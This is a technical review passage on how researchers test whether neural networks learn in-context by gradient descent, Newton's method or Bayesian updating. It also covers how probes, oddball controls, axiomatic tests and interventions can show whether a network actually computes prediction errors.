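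Changing the order of the examples does not change the predictions of ordinary gradient descent, ridge regression or least squares, which treat the examples as a batch. It can change the prediction of a method that makes one correction per example, but only if the examples conflict. In the prompt above, both orders give 5.04. If noise changes the second y from 4 to 6, one order gives 7.44 and the other gives 6.96. A reordering test therefore works better with noisy labels. Even with noisy labels, a network whose predictions do not depend on the order may be correcting errors one at a time, because a Kalman filter that estimates a fixed w does this but lowers its gain so that the order has no effect.

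When a prompt has fewer examples than features, many rules fit the examples perfectly. The single example x = (1, 1), y = 2 fits weights of (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1), which predict 2, 0 and 1 for the query (1, 0). By convention, least squares picks the smallest weights, (1, 1). Gradient descent from zero reaches the same weights because every update is a multiple of x. These prompts can therefore show which solution a network's predictions match, but they don't distinguish gradient descent run to the end from a formula that computes the weights directly.

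### Matching errors and matching predictions

Researchers often compare a network with a candidate algorithm by plotting the average error of each against the number of examples in the prompt. Similar curves are weak evidence that the network runs that algorithm, because different predictions can have the same error. If the right answer is 6, a network that predicts 5 and an algorithm that predicts 7 have the same squared error. Averaging over thousands of prompts can hide many such differences.

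Akyürek and colleagues instead averaged the squared difference between the two predictions over prompts. In this case the squared difference would be 4. They also gave the network many queries after the same examples and found the w that best fit its answers. Von Oswald and colleagues measured how much the prediction changes when the query changes slightly. In the toy example this sensitivity is 1 after one gradient step, 2 for least squares, and 0 for copying the nearest example.

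In comparisons by Deutch and colleagues, the apparent match between in-context learning and gradient descent depended on the measure used to compare them. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) cites these comparisons in its study of how transformers classify from examples.

### The gradient-descent experiments

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on prompts containing ten examples, each with ten input features and one output. Each prompt used a new random rule and had no noise. They then tuned the step size of one-step gradient descent and compared it with the trained layer on 10,000 new prompts. The two had the same average loss, and their predictions and sensitivities to the input agreed almost perfectly.

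When the researchers drew the inputs from a wider range than in training, the layer's loss rose along with that of gradient descent, because the tuned step was now too large. This is good evidence for gradient descent, since least squares would have stayed accurate. After a correction for scale, the trained weights also matched the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets performed equally well. The evidence is strong, but it only shows that the layer takes one gradient step from zero weights, and that step is a sum of products with no prediction to subtract. The architecture also left few alternatives, because linear attention can only add up products of its inputs.

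The researchers also applied the trained layer repeatedly, scaling each update to three quarters of its size, and the loss fell just as it did for repeated gradient steps. This came closer to error correction because the examples' y values changed between passes. Had they stayed the same, a second pass would have added the same amount again instead of a smaller correction. But the researchers added this repetition after training, during which the network used the layer only once.

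Networks with two and five layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. To match them, von Oswald and colleagues needed a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step, shrinking them most in the directions where they vary most. For the five-layer network, they fitted a step size and a shrinkage factor for each layer, ten numbers in all. Averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones now raised the loss, even after correcting for scale. The evidence is therefore weaker for the deeper networks, where gradient descent would need residuals.

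Akyürek and colleagues trained standard transformers on prompts of 40 examples, most of them with eight features. The predictions of their main network, which had 16 layers, agreed closely with those of least squares for almost any number of examples (normalised squared difference below 0.01). One gradient step, one pass of single-example corrections and nearest-neighbour rules matched the network less closely. With fewer than eight examples, the network's predictions matched those of the least-squares solution with the smallest weights.

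They then added noise to the y values. If the noise has variance σ² and the true weights have variance τ² around zero, ridge regression with penalty λ = σ²/τ² gives the predictions with the lowest expected error. For every combination of variances they tried, this penalty also best fitted the network's predictions. In this setting, the network's predictions match those of Bayesian inference.

The closest match depended on the network's depth. One-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, though even that fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. Akyürek and colleagues describe these as transitions between algorithms. However, a single algorithm that takes more steps in deeper networks could produce much the same sequence. In the toy example, one gradient step gives the same w as ridge regression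 with λ = 5, two steps match λ = 5/3, and more steps approach least squares, where λ = 0.

Akyürek and colleagues place these comparisons at Marr's computational level, not the algorithmic one. They also trained probes that could recover the sum of the products xy from the activations around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12. Gradient descent and a method based on averages would each produce both quantities, neither of which is a residual.

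### Newton's method

In the toy example, gradient descent halves the distance to the right answer at each step. A second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the loss, can get there much faster. Least squares needs w = s/c, and Newton's iteration finds z = 1/c without dividing, by repeating

z ← z(2 − cz)

Starting from z = 0.2, the prediction 3zs changes as follows.

| Prediction | Gradient descent | Newton's iteration |
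|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| Fourth | 5.625 | 5.977 |
| Fifth | 5.813 | 5.9999 |

The first two predictions are identical, so a network with only two steps could be running either method on this prompt. Later predictions diverge quickly because each Newton iteration squares the remaining fraction of the distance.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared the predictions at successive layers of trained transformers with the successive steps of Newton's iteration and gradient descent. Each middle layer advanced the predictions by about three Newton iterations, while gradient descent took exponentially more steps to reach the same accuracy. The transformers also learned from ill-conditioned data, on which gradient descent converges slowly. This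 is strong evidence against plain gradient descent as an account of deep networks. GD++ also corrects for curvature, so the two groups agree that deep networks use something better than plain gradient steps.

Newton's iteration never predicts y for any of the examples, so a network could use it to refine its answer layer by layer without computing any prediction errors. Each update adds z(1 − cz) to z, and the subtraction 1 − cz measures how far z is from being the inverse of c.

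Fu and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish that trained transformers work like this, either. They proved that a transformer can run k iterations with k layers plus a constant number, or about one iteration per layer. The trained layers advanced three times as fast, so they can't be following that construction unmodified. Another fast method might also produce the same sequence of predictions. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, proved that transformers can also approximate second-order methods for logistic regression, a standard way to predict which of two classes an item belongs to. Such proofs show that a transformer can implement these methods, but don't show that training produces them.

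### From small networks to language models

The networks in these experiments were trained only on regression prompts, with a loss that directly rewarded fitting the examples. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) asked whether the finding also holds for language models, which learn mostly from ordinary text. There is good reason to doubt it, because a model trained on a great deal of text could recognise a familiar task from a few examples instead of fitting a rule to them. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves limit their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems.

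Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, describe a direct test on TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights. They give it synthetic regression prompts and compare its mean squared error with that of one gradient step and of GD++. They also include prompts based on sine waves, which no linear rule fits. The paper reports no outcome for TinyLlama. Even equal errors would leave the algorithm open, since the model could be wrong by the same amount in a different direction. Comparing predictions prompt by prompt, with the inputs rescaled as in the table, would be more informative. (Fits of Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to the choices of Llama models are output tests too.)

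### Classifying from examples

Language models choose the next token from a fixed vocabulary, which is more like classification than regression. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) worked out one gradient step from zero for classification. With all weights at zero, the model gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C. The residual for an example is its label, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, minus 1/C. Subtracting 1/C lowers every class's score equally, which doesn't affect the final probabilities. So each class's score is again a sum over its examples, weighted by how well they match the query.

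In kernel gradient descent, a similarity function k(xᵢ, x_q) replaces the product xᵢ · x_q, so the boundary between classes can curve. Dragutinović and colleagues show that standard softmax attention can perform one such step, with a step size that depends on the prompt and shrinks when many examples lie near the query. They trained one-layer transformers on prompts that had, in one setup, 100 examples from five classes. They then compared the transformers with the gradient step on each of 512 prompts, measuring the loss, the entropy and the probability given to the right class. They conclude that linear and softmax attention both learn the solutions the researchers had constructed.

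However, the softmax version has the same formula as looking up earlier matches. Suppose attention gives weights of 0.5 and 0.3 to two examples of class A and 0.2 to an example of class B. The scores are then 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, up to a constant factor. One could call this a step of kernel gradient descent or a weighted vote among stored examples. No output test can separate the two descriptions, because they refer to the same calculation, which doesn't compare a prediction with a label.

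A network can also reproduce the labels in a prompt without error correction. Chandrupatla and colleagues trained a classifier that averages yᵢxᵢ over the examples and multiplies the result by a learned matrix and the query, which has the form of a single gradient descent step from zero weights. With 500 features, 20 examples and 20% of the example labels flipped, the classifier came to reproduce the labels in the prompt, including the wrong ones, while still classifying new queries correctly. This can happen because, when there are many features, an example's own label contributes strongly to the prediction for that example. Fitting noisy labels therefore isn't evidence that a network repeatedly compared its predictions with them.

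Zhang and Cao (2026) prove in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* that each layer of a softmax transformer can perform one step of normalised gradient descent, whose steps don't shrink as the loss falls. Several layers can therefore perform several steps. The loss is the sum of exp(−yᵢ xᵢ·θ) over the examples, where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label (1 or −1) and θ is the current parameter estimate, so an example that θ classifies badly gets a large weight in the next step. Softmax can compute these weights directly, which lets the network correct its errors without a unit that carries the label minus the prediction.

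Zhang and Cao also prove that a layer trained to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent learns normalised gradient descent instead. Knowing which algorithm supplied the training targets is therefore not enough to tell which one the network learned.

Lutz and colleagues go further and call gradient descent a misleading abstraction for in-context classification. To find the rule a transformer follows, they used the fact that the numbering of the features and classes is arbitrary. At every layer they shuffled both at random, applied attention, and undid the shuffle. This forced each layer to treat all features alike and all classes alike, and made the trained weights simple enough to read. Each layer first computes how strongly examples should influence one another:

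A = softmax(αXXᵀ + γYYᵀ)

X holds the inputs and Y the labels, so examples influence each other more if they have similar inputs and share a label. The layer then updates both:

X ← X + α′AX, Y ← Y + γ′AY

The first update moves examples of the same class closer together, and the second spreads label information between similar examples. A similar update to the query collects evidence for each class. Unlike ordinary gradient descent, which keeps the inputs fixed and changes a set of weights, this rule changes the inputs and never subtracts a prediction from a label.

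Lutz and colleagues compared the shuffled network with an ordinary one trained on the same task. They measured the predictions, the response to small changes in the query, and the influence of each example. Over 2,048 tasks, the two kinds of network were about as similar as two ordinary networks from different training runs. This is a much stricter test than comparing accuracy. But the researchers read the rule from the shuffled network, and their evidence that the ordinary one follows it too is that the two behave alike.

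The rule also suggests that examples without labels would be useful inputs. They would add nothing to a gradient step on the labelled examples, but the rule can use them to locate the classes more precisely. Lutz and colleagues trained new transformers on prompts that included unlabelled examples and found the same weight structure and form of update.

### Inferring hidden causes

In the tasks so far, each prompt consists of separate examples. Other experiments use sequences in which a hidden variable affects what comes next. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, generated sequences in which each token depends on one of the few tokens just before it. The probabilities that it depends on the token one back, two back and so on are fixed within a sequence but differ between sequences, so the network has to infer them from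 the prompt.

Mirror descent is a form of gradient descent that can keep a set of probabilities positive and summing to 1, here by multiplying them instead of adding to them. A single step from equal proportions first divides the credit for each token among the earlier positions. If the present token has a probability of 0.6 given the token one back and 0.2 given the token two back, those positions receive credits of 0.75 and 0.25. The step then averages the credits over the sequence and applies a softmax to get the estimated proportions.

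D'Angelo and Flammarion built a three-layer transformer that does this, and found that trained transformers matched its predictions and attention patterns. They also proved that the one-step estimate is a first-order approximation to the best possible Bayesian prediction, so the two will be hard to tell apart on many prompts. They should differ on long sequences, where the Bayesian estimate converges on the true proportions but the one-step estimate converges on a softmax of the average credits, which generally doesn't equal those proportions.

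In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state can change at random from one step to the next, and each observation depends on the current state. For example, the state could be whether the heating is working or broken, and the observation could be the temperature reading. The exact Bayesian method, the forward algorithm, adjusts the probability of each state to allow for a possible change, then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation.

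Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained small transformers on tasks like this, where they could calculate the exact answer at every position. Every sequence came from a new model with five states, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising. On sequences of the training length, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's probabilities and the exact ones was about 0.0001 nats. This divergence is zero only if two distributions are identical.

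They calculated it because their main measure, entropy, captures only how uncertain a prediction is. A network that gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same entropy as one that gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Error curves have the same problem, and the solution is again to compare whole predictions.

In another task, each sequence paired 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one to one and at random, and revealed the pairs one at a time. The transformers again came close to the exact probabilities. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, but a network doesn't need to keep a probability for each. After three pairs, it can rule out the three outputs already shown and give each of the other 17 a probability of 1/17. Bayes' theorem gives the same probabilities, so the match is little evidence of how the network represents uncertainty internally. Agarwal and colleagues therefore present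 their result as a claim about the function that relates the network's inputs to its outputs.

The architectures differed more on a recall task, in which the prompt listed 16 pairs and the network had to give the partner of a chosen item. The transformer scored 100%, and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, reached 97.8% after longer training. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.5%, no better than chance. Results like these help rule out algorithms that keep only a summary of the past.

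Agarwal and colleagues trained their networks on sequences of 20 observations from the hidden Markov models and also tested them on sequences of 30 and 50. A network that had learned the forward algorithm could apply the same update at every position, so it should keep tracking the exact probabilities. One that had learned a separate calculation for each position should begin to fail after the twentieth. Success on the longer sequences would be evidence that the network reuses one update, though that update need not compute errors.

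Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, ran a much broader test on 12 existing open language models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. They gave these language models sequences from 75 hidden Markov models and compared the predicted probabilities with those of several algorithms after 4 to 4,096 observations. The language models generally approached the best possible predictions as the sequences grew.

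No single algorithm matched the language models throughout. The researchers confidently ruled out only the Baum–Welch method, which estimates the hidden model explicitly. It did well on short sequences, where the language models were still improving. Of the three classes of algorithm that remained, two predict from a fixed number of recent observations, and the third uses statistics of pairs and triples of observations to update a belief about the state. If the researchers had tested fewer settings or only long sequences, one of these three might have appeared to be the algorithm the models use.

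Dai and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on a single hidden Markov model with three states. It attended mainly to the most recent observations, and its output weights were very close to those of the best linear predictor from the last eight. The network therefore averages directly over a window, without carrying a belief forward or computing a prediction error. This method predicts almost as well as the forward algorithm when old observations soon lose their relevance. A test could use a model whose hidden state seldom changes, and compare two sequences that end in the same eight observations but differ before that. The forward algorithm would give different predictions for the two sequences, but a strict eight-observation window would not.

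## Reading prediction errors out of a network's activations

When researchers can't tell from a network's outputs which of two algorithms it runs, they can look for the prediction error inside the network. The usual method, called decoding, is to calculate what the error should be at each step, then train a probe to recover it from the activations.

### The decoding test

To calculate the error, researchers need an estimate of the network's prediction. For a network that tracks the temperature of a room, they could assume that its prediction moves halfway to each new reading. If it moves only a third of the way, the errors they calculate after a sudden drop in temperature will be wrong from the second reading on. They could instead train a probe to read a prediction from the network's activations, then subtract that prediction from the next reading.

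They then run the network on many sequences and record its activations after each reading. They use some of the sequences to fit a probe that predicts the errors from the activations, and test it on the rest. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

A probe's success at decoding prediction error is weak evidence by itself that the network computes that error, because the error is the difference between the input and the prediction, so the input alone can correlate with it. If inputs and predictions vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between input and error is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A probe could therefore do quite well on a network that stores only its latest input. To check for this, researchers also train a probe on the recent inputs and test whether the probe trained on activations does better.

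### Networks trained to denoise Bach

Gupta and Tabas (2026), in *Prediction emerges in RNNs trained for perception*, asked whether a network would learn to predict if its training never rewarded prediction. They turned 700 Bach compositions into sequences of tokens. Each token is a list of 12 ones and zeros that records which pitch classes (all the Cs, all the C sharps, and so on) are sounding, and a new token begins whenever the set of notes changes. They added random noise to every number, with a standard deviation σ between 0.001 and 2.

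Gupta and Tabas trained 420 recurrent networks to take in the noisy tokens and report the clean version of the current one. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which each unit's new activation is a weighted average of its old activation and a newly computed value. They trained five networks for each combination of 14 noise levels and six sizes, which ranged from 8 to 256 hidden units.

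Their main example network had 64 units and was trained at σ = 0.25. On 140 test pieces its denoising loss was 0.023, against 0.040 for a model that received only the current noisy token, so the network was probably using its memory. The researchers then froze its weights and trained a new linear readout to predict the next token from the hidden state. They compared this readout with a trained first-order benchmark, which predicts the next token from the current one alone. The benchmark had the advantage of receiving the clean token, which the network never received. The readout still beat it by 0.45 standard deviations, though it did worse than a network trained on prediction from the start.

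For 64-unit networks, this advantage appeared at noise levels from 0.15 to 0.4. Gupta and Tabas explain the range with a simple calculation. If each of the 12 entries is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance of recovering the whole token from one noisy observation is

Φ(1/(2σ))¹²

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At σ = 0.15 this is above 0.99, so there is little for memory to add. It drops to 0.76 at σ = 0.25 and 0.26 at σ = 0.4. With still more noise, the observations say too little about the music for the network to learn its patterns.

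The result shows that the hidden state holds more information about the next token than a linear readout of the current token can provide. A network that only stored the last two chords might also pass this test, because in Bach the earlier chord also helps predict what follows. In that case the readout would compute the prediction from the stored chords, and the network itself may never compute one.

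Gupta and Tabas next defined the prediction error as e = x − x̂, where x is the clean token and x̂ is the readout's prediction from the previous hidden state. They compared its squared size with the squared size of the change in the hidden state. In one piece, BWV 111, the correlation was 0.85. But both quantities tend to be large when many notes change, so they calculated a partial correlation, which removes what the change in the clean token can explain. For the main network, the partial correlation was above zero in every test piece, but it was far smaller than the raw correlation. Among 64-unit networks, the average partial correlation peaked at 0.29, at σ = 0.4, which corresponds to roughly 8% of the remaining variation. Controlling more finely for the change in the music altered the partial correlation by less than 0.02.

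Even a high partial correlation would not favour error correction, because the averaging thermometer's state also changes in proportion to its error. This state changes at the second reading of 10, although the input has not changed, so the thermometer would pass the test without subtracting anything.

Decoding the error vector e is harder, because the probe must recover a signed value for each of the 12 pitch classes. Gupta and Tabas fitted ridge regressions from the hidden state to e on 70 pieces and tested them on the other 140. Their strictest baseline predicted e from the current and previous noisy tokens. The main network's probe beat that baseline in every piece, by 3.46 standard deviations overall. Among 64-unit networks, the result was robust at noise levels from 0.15 to just below 0.6. Networks with fewer than 32 units showed no such encoding.

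This is good evidence that the error can be read from the hidden state, and that the last two observations are not enough to explain it. However, x̂ depends on the whole piece so far, so a network that retains three or four tokens has an advantage over the baseline whether or not it computes errors. A baseline with a longer window of past tokens would be a harder test. The error is also defined using the clean token x, which the network never received, so the network could at best have compared its prediction with the noisy token or with its own denoised estimate.

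Gupta and Tabas froze the weights and trained readouts, but made no intervention, such as altering the hidden state to see whether denoising got worse. They conclude that the networks "rely on a predictive mechanism to support perception", which is a claim that the networks use their predictions. Their main evidence is that prediction appears at about the noise levels where memory starts to help. This is suggestive, but a network that simply remembers more when memory is useful would show the same pattern.

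### Why a probe can find an error that the network never computes

Suppose that, after an input arrives, one linear readout of the hidden state h recovers the input x and another recovers the earlier prediction p:

x = Ah + a

p = Bh + b

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

x − p = (A − B)h + (a − b)

If a network's state h linearly encodes both the input and the earlier prediction, the difference between those two readouts is also a linear readout of h, so a linear probe can recover the prediction error exactly. This is true whatever the network does with h. The result also holds approximately when the readouts are imperfect. If they have typical (root-mean-square) errors of 1 and 2 degrees, their difference has a typical error of at most 3 degrees.

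For example, suppose one unit holds the reading, 10, another holds the earlier prediction, 20, and the network outputs their average, 15. A probe with weights of 1 and −1 gives the error, −10. If we raise the first unit to 11 and lower the second to 19, the probe gives −8, but the output is still 15. The probe decodes the error exactly, even though changing the activations along the probe's direction doesn't change the output.

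Conversely, a probe could recover the input x from a network that stored the prediction p and the error x − p, because x = p + (x − p). Any two of the three quantities give the third, so decoding them does not show which two the network computed.

A successful probe rules out a network whose state contains only the new estimate. For example, a single unit that averages its prediction with its input holds 15 whether it predicted 20 and read 10 or predicted 10 and read 20, so no probe could recover the error from it. But the Bach networks keep more than the new estimate. Their training made the current token available to a linear readout (followed by a function that squeezes the result between 0 and 1), and a GRU carries part of its old state into the new one. A probe should therefore be able to decode errors from such networks whether or not they have error units. The same caution applies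 to the reward-error features that researchers have found in Llama language models.

### Repetition, adaptation and missing inputs

Most tests for error signals in brains use an oddball design, in which one stimulus repeats many times and a different one occasionally takes its place. The rare stimulus usually produces a larger response. *Validating electrical stimulation through the somatosensory system* explains that this difference mixes the effects of prediction error and adaptation.

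The many-standards control separates adaptation from the response to a violated pattern. Researchers present the same rare stimulus among many others that are equally rare, so it is still infrequent but no longer violates a pattern. Suppose a tone produces a response of 8 as the oddball and 5 in the control sequence, while the repeated tone produces 2. The oddball effect of 6 consists of 3 for adaptation (5 − 2) and 3 for the violation (8 − 5). *Modelling novelty detection in the thalamocortical loop* describes a version for touch, in which four neighbouring whiskers each receive a quarter of the deflections. *Mismatch Negativity (MMN) in Freely-Moving Rats with Several Experimental Controls* used the control to measure both effects, and found the strongest response to deviant sounds about 55 milliseconds after the sound. The design would transfer easily to the Bach networks. Researchers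 could play a chord rarely among repeats of another chord, then equally rarely among many different ones.

In a global oddball, the unexpected stimulus repeats the one before it, so adaptation cannot explain a strong response. For example, after many sequences of the form x, x, x, Y, the sequence x, x, x, x is unexpected. The evidence from brains for predictive coding looks weaker with global oddballs than with ordinary, local ones. In *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature*, Nejat, Maier and colleagues (2026) had ten language models score 31 papers for their agreement with three central hypotheses of predictive coding. Average scores on all three were lower for global than for local oddballs. These scores are only indirect evidence about neurons, but lower scores for global oddballs are what one would expect if adaptation accounts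 for part of the local oddball effect.

Researchers can also omit an expected input. *A Predictive Coding Perspective on Mismatch Negativity Impairment in Schizophrenia* notes that omissions can remove the effects of adaptation, since no new stimulus arrives to excite rested neurons. But when the input is zero, the error is 0 − p, so a unit that carries the prediction will correlate perfectly with the size of the error. To tell a prediction unit from an error unit, researchers also need trials in which the predicted input arrives, because only the error unit should then be inactive.

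### Slow drift

Two quantities that both change slowly often seem related by chance. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, showed that this can badly mislead studies of action values, which are a learner's estimates of the reward each action brings. In the usual model, the value of the chosen action changes by α(R − Q), where R is the reward, Q is the old value and α is the gain, so values drift over tens of trials. Earlier studies had reported that the activity of many neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, followed one of these values.

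Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an animal learning to choose between two actions, along with neurons whose firing depended on an action's value. The standard analysis classified 42% of these as value neurons. They then simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random, independently of the task, and the analysis classified 42% of those as value neurons too. It also linked the simulated animal's action values to 36% of neurons recorded from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, although these recordings came from unrelated experiments.

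This happens because the significance test treats every trial as independent evidence, although successive values of a slow signal largely repeat one another. More trials can make the problem worse, because they lower the test's threshold.

The proposed remedy is to compare each neuron's activity with the values from its own session and with those from other sessions. A real value neuron should match the values from its own session better. This test reduced false positives among the wandering neurons to about 10%, the rate expected by chance, but it detected only 29% of the real value neurons. In earlier recordings from the basal ganglia of rats, it reduced the proportion of apparent value neurons from 32% to 3.6%. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, a reply to this work, accepts that slow fluctuations make such signals hard to demonstrate rigorously.

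Another simulation used a learner that computes no values and instead adjusts its probability of choosing each action directly. The standard analysis classified 38% of the neurons carrying this probability as value neurons. The choice probability correlates with both action values, but in noisy data often only one of the correlations is significant, and the analysis then classified the neuron as representing a single value. Drift did not cause these errors. An internal signal can therefore match the variables of an algorithm that the system does not run.

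Drift is easy to control for in an artificial network by pairing the activations from one sequence with the errors from another and measuring how often the probe or correlation still appears to succeed. Signed errors are less prone to drift than predictions, because a good predictor would correct errors that stayed positive for long by predicting higher. The average size of the errors can still drift, for instance when a piece of music becomes less regular. As precautions, Gupta and Tabas sensibly treated each composition, not each token, as one piece of evidence in their significance tests, and left out silent passages, in which the network's slowly changing idle state would have created false correlations.

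### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn to solve the task itself instead of reading the solution from the network. A linear probe on 64 activations, with a constant term, can generally fit any target values for 65 examples exactly, even random ones. Testing on new data exposes this memorising, but a probe with hidden layers could still pass by learning a calculation that the network never performs.

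*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself rather than from the network's representations. Suppose a probe identifies the part of speech of each word. In the control task, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these labels, so the probe has to learn them itself. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes of similar accuracy.

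*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects to how this control is built. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same random label. The best strategy in the control task is therefore to memorise words, which makes it quite unlike the real task.

The objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) suggests that a control should share any feature of the real task that a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a hidden state (copying it into another run) will recover the right answer. These probes could exploit position, because states from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often than later ones. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label. The other shuffles the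 real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can't outperform it just by knowing the position. All 50 of the main probes did better than this shuffled control.

Prediction errors need the same precaution because they often shrink as a sequence goes on and its pattern becomes clear. A probe that recovered only the position would partly predict their size. Shuffling the errors among sequences at each position would show how much of the probe's score comes from position alone.

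The subtraction argument still applies when control tasks are used. The readout A − B is as simple as the readouts for x and p, and the error is a function of the hidden state. A probe for the error would therefore score well on new data and have high selectivity, even in a network that never subtracts p from x.

### The axiomatic test

A signal may also track something that only resembles a signed error, such as surprise. If a network predicts 20, readings of 10 and 30 give errors of −10 and 10 but are equally surprising. Squaring the errors removes their sign, so a measure that does this, like the correlation with state changes in the Bach networks, can't be used to distinguish a signed error from surprise.

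A signal that correlates with prediction error may instead reflect only the outcome. In *No unified reward prediction error in local field potentials*, Stenner, Rutledge and colleagues (2015) recorded from electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, while epilepsy patients gambled for small sums. In all five patients with usable recordings, signals after the outcome correlated with the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. When the researchers tested the two terms separately, the signals differed between gains and losses, but expected reward did not have the opposite effect to received reward, as it would if the signals encoded a prediction error.

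Caplin and Dean offer a more general test in *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics* (2008). It concerns the hypothesis that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, signals reward prediction errors. Researchers had usually assumed a learning rule, calculated the errors it implied, and looked for brain activity that correlated with them. Caplin and Dean simulated one such experiment and found that the reward alone followed almost the same path over time as the errors from two different learning rules. A correlation with any one of the three was therefore poor evidence for that one over the other two.

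They asked instead what every reward prediction error must do, whatever the learning rule and however rewarding each prize is. A person holds a lottery with known odds and then learns which prize it has produced. Let δ(z, p) be the response to receiving prize z from lottery p. For prizes and lotteries that can occur together, the axioms are:

- If δ(z, p) > δ(z′, p), then δ(z, p′) > δ(z′, p′). A prize that produces the higher response in one lottery does so in every lottery.
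- If δ(z, p) > δ(z, p′), then δ(z′, p) > δ(z′, p′). A lottery that raises the response to one prize, compared with another lottery, raises it for every prize.
- If z and z′ were both certain, their responses are equal. A fully expected prize produces no error, however good or bad it is.

With two prizes, a signal that satisfies all three axioms can always be described as a reward prediction error, for some choice of rewards and expectations. Further axioms are needed when there are more prizes. The table applies the three axioms to a lottery in which the player either wins or loses $5.

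| Outcome | Chance of winning | Signed error | Surprise (size of error) | Reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 25% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Win | 75% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Win | 100% | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Loss | 25% | −2.5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| Loss | 75% | −7.5 | 7.5 | −5 |
| Loss | 0% | 0 | 0 | −5 |

The signed error satisfies every axiom. Surprise violates the first axiom, because a win is more surprising than a loss when the chance of winning is 25%, but less surprising when it is 75%. Surprise also violates the second, because better odds of winning lower the response to a win but raise the response to a loss. The reward alone violates the third, because a certain win and a certain loss produce different responses.

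In *Testing the Reward Prediction Error Hypothesis with an Axiomatic Model*, Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010) applied the test to brain scans. Activity in the striatum satisfied the axioms, but activity in the anterior insula, a region of the cortex, violated them and may instead reflect how salient an outcome is.

The test can also reject signals that look convincing in a simpler comparison. In *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning*, Liu, Linnell and Bach (2026) measured skin conductance, pupil size, heartbeat and breathing while people received electric shocks. In data from 264 people, all four responses differed between unexpected and expected omissions of the shock, as an error signal would. For another 29 people, different cues signalled a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a shock. The researchers found no evidence that any response rose or fell steadily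 with that chance, which is incompatible with both signed errors and surprise. They could not test the third axiom, because no cue was always followed by a shock.

That axiom is hard to test in any noisy experiment because it requires finding no difference. *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* reports a magnetic brain signal that met the requirement, but a noisy measurement can also appear to meet it by missing a real difference. In an artificial network, researchers can record activations exactly and decide in advance how small a difference counts as none.

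Researchers could run the test on a network by replacing the lotteries with contexts and the prize with the next input. In the Bach networks, for instance, the same chord could follow passages that make it likely, unlikely or nearly certain. The test is most informative for single units, or for directions found without training a probe on the errors. A trained probe could itself subtract a stored prediction from a stored input, and it would then satisfy the axioms even if the network never makes that subtraction.

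## Changing an error signal to see whether the network uses it

To test whether a network uses a prediction error that a probe has found, researchers change the candidate signal while the network is running and let the rest of the calculation continue. If the network uses the signal to correct its estimate, its later outputs should change by an amount the researchers can calculate beforehand.

### What each intervention changes

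Ablation usually sets a signal to zero or to its average over many inputs. Clamping holds it at a value that the researcher chooses. Activation patching replaces it with the value it had when the network processed another input. An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test a candidate algorithm. The researcher picks a variable in the algorithm, works out what the algorithm would output if that variable took its value from the other input, and checks whether the patched network gives the same output.

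These methods usually change everything that a unit sends out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes a narrower method called path patching, which replaces only what one component sends to another. The first component's other connections carry their usual values.

If a network updates its estimate h by the rule h ← h + Ke, where e is the error and K the gain, holding e at zero should keep the estimate at its current value. The thermometer network would go on predicting 20 in the cold room, whatever it read. Adding d to the error should raise the next estimate by Kd, and subtracting d should lower it by Kd. Changing a unit that carried only the size of the error, or that fed only an alarm, would not move the estimate in this way.

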